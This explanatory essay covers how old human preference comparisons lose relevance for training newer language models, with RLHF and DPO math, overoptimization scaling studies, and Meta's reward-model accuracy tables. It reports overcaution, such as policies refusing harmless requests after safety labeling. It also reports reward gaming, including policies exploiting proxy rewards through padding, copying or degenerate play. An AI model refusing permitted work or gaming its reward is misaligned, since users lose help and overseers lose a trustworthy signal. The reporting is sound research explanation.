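# How human preference data ages as language models change

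## What a stored human comparison records, and how it ages

Human preference data records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers use it late in training, once a language model can already produce fluent text. They rely on human judgments because nobody can write a formula for a clear summary or a kind tone, but most people can tell which of two attempts they prefer. Gathering these judgments takes a lot of time and money, so developers keep them for later models. Researchers who can't afford to gather their own train on the few sets that companies have published. One of these sets, from 2020, was still in use in 2025.

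The responses in an old record came from an old model. Later models write differently and get different requests, so it is unclear how far judgments of the old responses can still guide their training. New human labels are expensive, but a model trained too hard against a poor signal can get worse while its scores go up.

### How a comparison is made

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips before his first date, a trip to the beach. In one model's summary, he is going out with a girl he met a few days ago and wonders what to bring. In another's, it is his first date ever, he is cycling to the beach, and he is nervous. Given two such summaries, a labeller picks the one that would better convey the post to someone who cannot read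 it.

The stored record holds the post, the two summaries and the choice. According to *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), it also holds an identifier for the worker and a note of how each summary was produced. The note matters because the summaries came from different sources. Some came from the model in training at the time, which researchers call the policy and treat as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Others came from that model's starting version, from simpler baselines, or from the Reddit user who wrote the post.

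A comparison records which of two responses a person preferred, not whether either was good. Nathan Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on training from human feedback, stresses that the chosen answer is often only better than the one beside it. Both may be wrong, or both may be right. Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is, as Anthropic's early one did with an eight-point scale, but training usually reduces the rating to a win or loss.

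The record is also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers carefully, but the labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. So even when the comparisons were new, a different careful reader would have made the opposite choice in roughly one case in four.

### From choices to scores

Training needs numbers, and a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 supplies them. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, part of a course that goes with the book, writes it as

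$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 between two responses' scores means even odds. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps. A score therefore has no meaning on its own, which is why Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

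The formula is a convenience, and Lambert says bluntly that people fit it poorly. Their preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on framing. Preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that cannot be reproduced by giving each response a single score.

### How RLHF and DPO use the comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, works in two stages. The first builds a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Stiennon and colleagues started from a summarizer that had already learned to imitate human summaries, gave it an extra layer with a single output, and adjusted it to make this quantity small, on average, over all the comparisons:

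$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the summary that the labeller chose and $y^{-}$ the one passed over. A pair that the reward model ranks correctly with a gap of 1 adds 0.31 to the loss. The same gap in the wrong direction adds 1.31.

In the second stage the labellers go home. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The full reward is

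$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the supervised model it began as, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure in nats (units of the natural logarithm) of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The method worked: people preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size.

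Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it stops the summaries from becoming too unlike those that the reward model saw in training. The second reason implies that the labels have a limited reach. It also assumes that the policy's starting model writes summaries like the labelled ones, because the penalty holds the policy near that model. In 2020 the starting model was a supervised model that had written some of the labelled summaries, so the penalty also kept the policy close to what the labellers had seen. A developer who applies the same labels to a later model can keep the penalty, but it will hold the policy near a model whose writing no labeller saw.

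Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model. The trick is a short piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the average of $R$ makes each response likely in proportion to $\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turn that around, and the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The extra term cancels in a Bradley–Terry gap, so one can put the policy's own probabilities where the scores used to be and minimize

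$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

directly on the stored pairs. The experiments in *From r to Q* (2024) did this with OpenAI's 64,832 summary comparisons and $\beta = 0.1$. At that setting, a predicted 73% preference requires the policy to raise the chosen summary's odds against the rejected one by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000 (less drastic than it sounds, since the probability of a whole summary is a product over dozens of words). The policy was Pythia, an open model that had written none of the summaries.

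In ordinary DPO, the policy generates no text during training. It learns only from people's choices between stored texts, so coverage (whether those texts resemble what the policy would generate) matters even more than in RLHF.

### Four ways a comparison ages

If a labeller preferred one summary to another in 2020, that remains true however models change. But the comparison becomes less relevant to the choices a developer needs to make now. Four separate changes can cause this, and a fix for one may not help with another.

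Preference data can become less useful as models' responses change. Suppose most of the labelled pairs compare an accurate summary with one that contains an invented detail. A reward model fitted to them learns to penalize invented details. Once a later model has stopped inventing details, the old choices give little help in ranking its summaries. The later model may also have good or bad habits that no labelled response showed, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them.

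Even new comparisons can leave out kinds of responses that the reward model will have to score. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at OpenAI in which people rated responses to a mixture of unsafe and harmless requests. Only a third of the data for harmless requests included a refusal as an example of a bad answer. The resulting reward model scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers, and the policy trained with it refused every harmless request in the test set. These safety comparisons made up about 1% of the reward model's data. The team added refusals as bad examples and trained again. A developer who reuses old comparisons runs the same risk and is less likely to notice it, because the gaps depend on how the new model's responses differ from those of the old models.

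Prompts also change, as people bring longer and harder tasks to better models and new kinds of users arrive. When annotators at OpenAI ranked responses to users who spoke of self-harm, some favoured answers that gave an American suicide hotline, which doesn't help a user in another country. Such labels are misleading when the model's users live elsewhere. Preference data can still be useful after prompts change. Stiennon and colleagues gave news articles to a policy they had trained on Reddit posts, and its summaries came close in quality to the human-written references without any labels for news. The task had stayed the same, which probably helped a great deal.

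A change of standards can make an old label favour the wrong response. A refusal that deserved top marks under last year's guidelines can be a fault under this year's. Mu and colleagues observe that safety data can go out of date as guidelines change with the abilities of models and the behaviour of users, and OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, repeats the warning. When Mu and colleagues tested this, a policy trained against a reward model with outdated safety labels refused too many harmless requests.

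That result is weaker evidence of aging than it looks, because the current human labels had a similar effect. In a human evaluation, the model trained on them wrongly refused about 15% of harmless requests, compared with 2% for a model trained without safety labels. So some of the excess caution probably comes from how people label safety data in any year.

OpenAI addressed this by moving the standard out of the labels and into written rules. A language model judges whether statements such as "contains a short apology" or "passes judgment on the user" are true of each response, and a weighted sum of its answers is added to the ordinary reward. When a guideline changes, researchers edit a rule instead of relabeling thousands of responses. Adding these rules to the outdated reward model improved safety and cut needless refusals by 10%. The method suits standards that can be stated explicitly.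 Mu and colleagues concede that the quality of an essay is much harder to write down, and the method offers no such substitute for old human comparisons of essays.

The last change is that model outputs become too hard for raters to judge. A labeller can check a summary of a Reddit post in a minute, but a long proof or a large program is much harder to check. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that people cannot consistently evaluate what capable systems produce, because they lack the expertise, time or money. Collecting fresh labels does not solve this problem, since it affects the new labels too. Old comparisons may even be more reliable, because they concern outputs that people could still assess.

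In practice, several of these changes happen together. Le and colleagues, for example, trained reward models on one preference set and tested them on another. Their sets included the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, from 2022, and HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA published in 2025. Preferred responses average 56 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Anthropic's set and 389 in HelpSteer3, while prompts average 162 tokens in Anthropic's set and 565 in HelpSteer3. The annotators also worked under different instructions.

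A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the older Anthropic labels picked the response humans preferred in 72.6% of held-out Anthropic pairs and 67.8% of the newer HelpSteer3 pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.3% on HelpSteer3 pairs but only 61.0% on Anthropic pairs. On each dataset, training on the other dataset's labels lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The newer data had no general advantage, which suggests that accuracy drops because the training and test data don't match, and that the data's age is only a rough sign of this mismatch. Le and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of prompts, responses and labelling rules.

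The researchers did isolate the effect of labeller quality by having a small model label data for a larger one, as a stand-in for a rater less capable than the model being trained. Averaged over all their transfers between datasets, moving to an unfamiliar dataset lowered accuracy by 5.2 points even with the original labels, and the weak labels lowered it by only about 1.2 points more under the simplest training method. This was a mild test of what happens when models outgrow their raters, because the two models were close in ability. On Anthropic's data, the small model scored 69.5% and the large one 72.6%. Nobody knows whether the gap between people and future systems will be that small.

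Of the four, the change in responses is the hardest to avoid. It happens every time a developer trains a new model, even if the users, guidelines and raters stay the same.

### Fresh responses and fresh labels

A model can train on its own current output and still get old feedback. In the second stage of RLHF, every response is seconds old, but the reward model that scores it relies on human choices that may be weeks old, or years old if the developer used a public dataset. Old responses can also get new labels. When guidelines change, a team can ask annotators for new judgments of old responses, which updates the standard but adds no information about how the new model writes.

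The standard terms for preference training don't show whether people have judged the current model's responses. In *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) call training on-policy if the model generates its own training responses, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere. Training is online if those responses can be judged as they are generated, and offline if the judgments were stored beforehand. The judge can be a reward model. A model trained in 2026 on its own responses, scored by a reward model fitted to human labels from 2020, would therefore count as both on-policy and online, even if no person had read anything it wrote.

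A second problem with the term "on-policy" is that people use it in two senses. In the strict sense, used in reinforcement learning, the data for an update must come from the policy as it stands at that update. Gao and colleagues conclude that responses sampled from the starting model become off-policy as soon as training changes the model at all. Human labelling can rarely meet that standard. Stiennon and colleagues sent comparisons out in large batches and retrained between them, and a policy can go through thousands of training steps while a batch is being labelled.

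People who collect preference data therefore use "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert uses it for data from the current family of models, such as data from the checkpoint (a saved state of the model) that the next stage of training will start from. He argues that models have different writing habits, so comparing two responses from a closely related model tests the distinctions that training will need. He believes such data is particularly important for RLHF but admits that the need for it "is not well documented". From here on, "on-policy" has this looser sense.

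### The public sets

Four collections of human comparisons recur in published research. The years below are publication years, so people did the labelling in those years or earlier.

| Set | Published | What people compared, and how much of it | A later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization | 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts by OpenAI's models of the time and by the posts' writers; 64,832 comparisons in the original count | Training data for a summarizer in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) |
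| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 2022 | Pairs of replies from an early Anthropic assistant, in about 170,000 chats | Reward models in Le and colleagues, 2026 |
| NVIDIA HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Model responses that carry ratings, with direct preferences added later | NVIDIA's open Nemotron models |
| NVIDIA HelpSteer3 | 2025 | Model responses across many tasks and languages, with several annotators grading their preferences; Le and colleagues draw on 17,708 training pairs | Reward models in Le and colleagues, 2026 |

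*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports 92,000 comparisons in OpenAI's summarization set, while the 2025 paper on curiosity-driven training lists 93,000 for training and another 86,000 for validation. Two studies that both name "the OpenAI summarization data" may therefore not have used the same training data.

OpenAI also records the origin of each summary. This lets later users pick out the pairs whose writers most resemble a new model, which they couldn't do if the sources were unknown.

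### Buying comparisons, and what the laboratories keep to themselves

Companies mostly buy their comparisons from specialist vendors. Lambert, who commissioned human data at Hugging Face, describes the process. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed written instructions. A small contract, worth around $500,000, then runs for about six weeks, and the vendor delivers a batch of labels each week. The early batches are used for calibration, and the buyer discards a larger share of them. By the fourth or fifth week, the buyer hopes to see its model improve.

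On this timetable, the data can become outdated before the last batch arrives. If the team retrains its model halfway through, the first batches compare outputs from the old version. The team often can't wait for a better checkpoint, because vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead. Lambert describes inexperienced teams that reach the final weeks without any gains and have to keep paying for comparisons of outputs from a model they have little confidence in. He estimates that developers spend millions of dollars on labels they never use to train a final model.

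Outsiders know very little about the preference datasets that the large laboratories own. Companies normally keep their instructions to labellers private; OpenAI published one set in 2022 and later took it down. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer to release the data. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it. Outsiders also don't know the balance between human labels and model labels in the latest systems. The work of Mu and colleagues shows that OpenAI still had its superseded safety labels in 2024 and could train a reward model on them. It is not public whether any laboratory uses such labels to train the models it sells, or for how many generations.

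## Reward models trained once: Atari games in 2017, simulated labels in 2022

Laboratories rarely publish the results of reusing old labels on a new model, but researchers can reproduce the problem on a small scale in a single training run. They collect all the comparisons at the start, fit a reward model, and leave it unchanged while the policy learns. By the end, the policy behaves in ways that no labeller judged. Researchers tried this with Atari agents in 2017 and with language models in 2019. In 2022, a team at OpenAI measured how far a policy can move before more training against a fixed reward model makes the policy worse.

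### Atari agents with early labels only

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play seven Atari games without access to the score. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that showed better play. A reward model fitted to those choices then guided the agent's training. Labelling normally continued throughout training. The first 500 comparisons showed an untrained agent making random moves, and another 5,000 came in gradually as the agent learned. The researchers trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that recent play would carry enough weight.

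Christiano and colleagues then ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method to see how much it matters. They collected all the labels at the start of training, and report that performance was poor on both the Atari games and simulated robots. A shortage of labels can't explain the Atari result, because those agents still had 5,000 comparisons, almost as many as usual. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

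Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent encounters different situations as it learns. A reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the game's true reward, and an agent that maximizes that part can behave bizarrely. In Pong, the missing part was probably the reward for winning points. A paddle that moves at random misses most balls and hardly ever beats the opponent, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and very few won ones. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback during training, not just once beforehand.

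In this ablation, a program rather than a person labeled each pair of clips, and it always chose the one with the higher true game score. The labels therefore contained no mistakes and stayed correct throughout training. The agents failed because the labels covered too few of the situations that came up later. This is strong evidence about the cause, though there were only three runs per game, and the endless volleys did not appear in every run.

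Labelling throughout training can still leave gaps in the preference data, because new labels are useful only if the policy's behaviour varies enough to compare. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, continued the work on nine games with up to 6,800 labels each, most of them again from a program. In Montezuma's Revenge, which demands a lot of exploration, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress because their clips were too similar for the labels to convey much. Agents that started by imitating a recording of a person playing did better.

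A reward model can also depend on the policy that trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used finished reward models to train new policies from scratch. Some of the reward models failed, and how badly depended on their design and on the mix of behaviour in their training data. The experiments used small simulated control tasks, but a developer who trains a new language model with an old reward model is doing the same thing, and good results with the original policy don't guarantee that it will work.

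### The same test on text

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. The team worried that a reward model trained on the original model's text would have to score very different text later. In one version, people judged only the original model's writing. In the other, they judged the policy's current writing throughout training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times on all the labels gathered so far. Labellers from Scale AI, which had also supplied the training labels, then chose between the finished models.

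| Task | Labels for each model | Preferred the model with labels gathered during training | Preferred the model with labels gathered beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continue a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarize a Reddit post | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarize a news article | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Early labels were good enough for style. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because language models need very few examples to recognize a cheerful sentence. Later labels helped with summaries, and the model trained without them often got facts wrong.

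The size of that advantage is uncertain. The paper's introduction gives the Reddit figure as 71%, not 64%. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs, and runs varied a great deal. In the same evaluation, a Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, probably because of this variation rather than any harm from the extra labels. Still, the advantage was about the same size on both kinds of summary.

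Collecting labels during training also caused problems. By the time the team identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. Labellers favoured summaries that copied from the original, apparently because copying is quick to check. The final models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, and labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries by huge margins. Ziegler and colleagues blame their failure to catch this on collecting labels during training. They planned to collect labels in batches instead, and OpenAI's 2020 summarization project did so.

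In an early version, labellers scored each text from 1 to 10, and these ratings aged too. The scores drifted during training as people got used to the policy's changing output, so a 7 from the first week did not mean the same as a 7 from the last. Comparisons are less exposed to this problem because the labeller judges two texts side by side.

### A model in place of the labellers

Neither study measured how far a policy can move before an old reward model stops being useful. That would take fresh human judgments at many points in many training runs, at great expense. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the cost by replacing people with a model. (This is Leo Gao of OpenAI, not the Gao of the 2024 survey on preference learning.)

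Their stand-in was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early assistant. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold reward model. The policy wrote pairs of answers to ordinary requests, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred. The team set aside 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

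The team then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores. The proxy received no new labels during optimization. Both scores rose at first, but eventually the gold score started to fall while the proxy score kept rising, which is known as overoptimization.

The 2022 experiments used two optimization methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. The policy's parameters stay fixed, but the distribution of selected answers has a KL divergence from the original policy of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

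Simple formulas fitted the gold score in both cases. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constant $a$ determines how fast the score climbs, and $b$ determines how soon it starts to fall. Both are fitted separately for each method. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000, then used it to predict results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The results matched the prediction, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

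With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, values chosen for illustration, the reinforcement-learning formula gives a gain of 1 at $d = 1$, because $\ln 1 = 0$. The slope of the curve is $a - b - b \ln d$, or $0.6 - 0.4 \ln d$. It reaches zero when $\ln d = 1.5$, so the gold score peaks at $d = 4.5$, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.79. Further training reduces the gain to 1.35 at 64 nats and to zero at $d = 12.2$, or 148 nats. At that point the policy is no better than when it started, and more training makes it worse. A developer who can see only the proxy's score can't detect this decline.

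With the same constants, the best-of-$n$ formula peaks at 1.6 nats, equivalent to picking the best of about 12 answers. Picking the best of about 1,400 would be no better than picking one at random. The KL figures for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning can't be compared directly, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same amount of optimization.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given KL distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. In *Over Optimization*, another chapter of his book, Lambert takes the opposite view, that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given distance.

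Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization against the proxy than the smaller policy did, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. That is mildly encouraging for training a larger model with an old reward model. But the team tried only two sizes, and both policies came from the GPT-3 family and had learned from the same human demonstrations.

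### How more comparisons move the peak

More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. To see the effect on the peak, suppose that extra data lowers $b$ and leaves $a$ at 1:

| $b$ | KL divergence at the peak | Gain at the peak | KL divergence where the gain returns to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 7 nats | 1.36 | 55 nats |
| 0.40 | 20 nats | 1.79 | 148 nats |
| 0.35 | 41 nats | 2.24 | 303 nats |

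Lowering $b$ slightly, from 0.40 to 0.35, doubles the distance the policy can travel before the peak and raises the peak by a quarter. These numbers are again illustrative. In the actual experiments, $a$ and $b$ changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes through the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one, while a single pass through four times as many comparisons did substantially better. A developer with few old labels therefore can't compensate for the shortage by training on them longer.

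Four years later, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reported a clearer pattern. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score rose in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which increases by only 12% when $M$ goes from 10,000 to 100,000. The paper's theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with $\ln M$, so ten times the data justifies about 2.3 more nats.

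The slow growth is better established than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, while formulas with faster growth fitted much worse. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues used only best-of-$n$ sampling and a calculation that reweights a fixed pool of answers. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

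If the pattern holds more widely, a laboratory with 100,000 old comparisons would gain little from another 100,000 of the same kind. Aouad and colleagues drew all their responses from one model, so their results don't show what 100,000 comparisons of a newer model's responses would add.

### Why the gold score falls

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation error, meaning that the proxy's scores become unreliable for answers unlike the ones it trained on, because ordinary noise can't explain it. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus a random error, with quality and error both normally distributed and equally variable. Choosing answers with higher scores then selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happen to raise the score. On average, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but doesn't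 fall.

Suppose the labelled answers run from 50 to 150 words, and the longer answer in each pair usually wins because it leaves less out. A reward model fitted to these pairs can predict the winner from completeness or from length. The data doesn't separate the two, and length is easier to detect, so the reward model gives longer answers higher scores.

Optimization then makes the policy write longer answers, because they score higher. Up to 150 words, the extra text still tends to add something useful. Past that point it is padding, but the score keeps rising. The old policy never wrote padded answers, so the reward model had no examples of them losing to learn from. OpenAI has seen this in practice, with policies that gave very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Testing the reward model on held-out pairs from the old data wouldn't reveal the problem, because those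 pairs don't include padded answers either.

In one example from the experiments, a small proxy chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When it had 10 answers to choose from, it picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When it had 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. That answer scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. The larger set was more likely to include an answer that the proxy badly overrated.

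Better labels would not necessarily prevent this. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted reward models directly to the true reward in simple grid games and Atari games, with no human choices involved. The models often relied on cues that would fail in a changed environment. In one hypothetical variation of a grid game, the reward model would have sent the agent towards an object that destroyed its goal. In another altered grid, the scores were distorted, but the agent still learned to play well.

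Extrapolation is a more immediate problem for a later model. In the 2022 experiments, the policy had written the labelled answers itself, so its KL divergence from its starting point also measured how far it had moved from the labelled data. For a later model trained on the same labels, KL divergence from its own starting point doesn't measure that distance, so the value at which these curves peak doesn't show how far the model can safely move.

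### What a gold model leaves out

The gold model is itself a reward model, trained once on human comparisons and not updated since. As the policy moves away from the kind of answer people judged, the gold model has to extrapolate too, and it can get it wrong, as the riddle shows. When the proxy chose from 30,000 answers, it picked a pothole, described as a structural weakness that damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55, above the sponge. An experiment that treats gold scores as the truth counts that as an improvement.

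The curves therefore measure how far a policy departs from the gold model's preferences, not from people's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn that reward models may make similar mistakes. If the gold model and the proxy both score confident answers too highly, both scores will rise as the policy produces more of them, and the curves won't show the problem. With human judges, the decline might begin earlier than the curves suggest.

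A fixed gold model also applies the same standard throughout, so it can't reproduce what happens when a company changes its guidelines or when answers become too difficult for people to check. These experiments isolate the effect of changing responses, which makes them easy to interpret but narrower than the problem developers face. Researchers still rely on gold models because human feedback is expensive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights old comparisons to suit a new policy, and its experiments also use gold models.

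A 2022 test stayed closer to human judgment. As Lambert describes it, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a preference dataset in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. The same pattern therefore appears without a gold model. This check is also limited, because two reward models trained on the same dataset could both overrate a flaw that appeared in none of its responses.

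## Meta's chat models: reward-model accuracy on each new batch of labels

In the gold-model experiments, researchers could change the responses and hold everything else fixed. When a company trains a series of chat models and pays people to compare each model's responses, its prompts, annotators and instructions change along with the models. Meta has described this process in two papers, one from 2023 on Llama 2 and one from 2026 on the AI characters that people chat with in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For the 2026 paper, Meta tested reward models from four dates on human choices from the same four dates, which comes close to measuring directly how labels age.

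### Llama 2's weekly batches

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected the comparisons used to train an open chat model. Annotators wrote a prompt, read responses from two variants of the model and chose one. They then rated the difference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first batch held 5,561 and the last 249,356, because Meta kept adding annotators and they worked faster with practice. The last three batches supplied 45% of the total.

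Meta used these labels to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, and collected comparisons of the latest version's responses before each new round. Anthropic had worked in a similar way in 2022. Touvron and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the chat model's responses change and the reward model hasn't trained on any of the new ones. They held out 1,000 examples from each batch for testing, but the accuracy figures in their tables pool the batches, so readers can't see how accurate an early reward model was on later responses.

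Meta started with about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, including OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's chats, because its own labels had not yet arrived. Once they had, the team tried various mixtures and found no sign that the public comparisons did harm. It kept some of them because it expected the variety to make the reward model harder for the policy to exploit. The team also trained a separate reward model on public data alone to check whether the main one was drifting away from human preferences, and saw no drift.

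Old responses were also useful. Meta trained RLHF-V3 only on responses that RLHF-V2 had written and the reward model had picked, and the new version got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best responses from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues say this fixed the problem, but they give no figures.

### How accuracy can fall when nothing has aged

The Llama 2 data also shows why a falling score on new batches is weak evidence of aging. The final reward models did much better on pairs where the annotator saw a clear difference:

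| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness reward model on helpfulness pairs | Safety reward model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

If half the pairs in an early batch were significantly different and half were close calls, the helpfulness reward model would score about 68%. If close calls made up 90% of a later batch, the same reward model would score about 57% because the test would be harder. Something like this happened at Meta, where the share of close calls rose dramatically from batch to batch because better chat models tend to produce two good answers, and people find it hard to choose between them.

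The prompts presumably got harder too, since Meta told annotators to begin with simple requests and move on to harder ones. Touvron and colleagues cite reward scores, which fell from batch to batch, as confirmation. This evidence is weak, because Meta's later paper reports that average scores tend to reflect a conversation's style and length instead of its difficulty.

Reward models can differ in accuracy because their annotators followed different instructions, even when the labels are the same age. Meta gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. On helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness reward model scored 63.2% and the safety reward model scored 56.2%. Age does not explain this seven-point gap, because Meta collected both kinds of label over the same weeks and on the same family of models. The instructions may not explain all of it either, because the safety prompts were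 also more hostile.

Comparing scores between datasets is even riskier. The final helpfulness reward model scored 75.5% on OpenAI's old summaries and 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness chats, but 63.2% on Meta's own pairs, probably because the responses in each of Meta's pairs were closer in quality. The higher scores therefore don't show that the model suited the old responses better than the new ones.

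### Four reward models and four batches

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to avoid stale data. Users of Meta's apps create characters with names, traits and instructions, and other people chat with them. Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta trained 15 versions of the underlying model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. After each release, the team collected conversations with the new version, sent a selection to annotators, retrained the reward model on all the comparisons so far and used it to train the next version. Meta still included some older preference data from Llama 3.1 to preserve the model's general skills.

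Annotators worked in two ways. In static annotation, they read a finished conversation and judged alternative replies to its last message. In interactive annotation, they chatted with a character and judged two replies at every turn. In both cases they chose the more engaging reply. Some replies came from a pool of models, and others from a model prompted to rewrite a reply.

The team then tested four reward models on four batches of labels. Each model had been trained on all the data up to a given date in 2024. Bold marks the batches that were already in a model's training data.

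Accuracy on static chat:

| Newest training data | Batch of 23 September | Batch of 18 October | Batch of 18 November | Batch of 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | **72.5%** | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | **71.5%** | **72.1%** | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | **73.2%** | **74.3%** | **72.5%** | 61.9% |
| 29 December | **74.2%** | **73.5%** | **75.4%** | **74.2%** |

Accuracy on interactive chat:

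| Newest training data | Batch of 23 September | Batch of 18 October | Batch of 18 November | Batch of 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | **60.8%** | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 October | **63.4%** | **64.4%** | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November | **64.5%** | **62.4%** | **62.8%** | 54.6% |
| 29 December | **64.4%** | **63.1%** | **64.8%** | **66.9%** |

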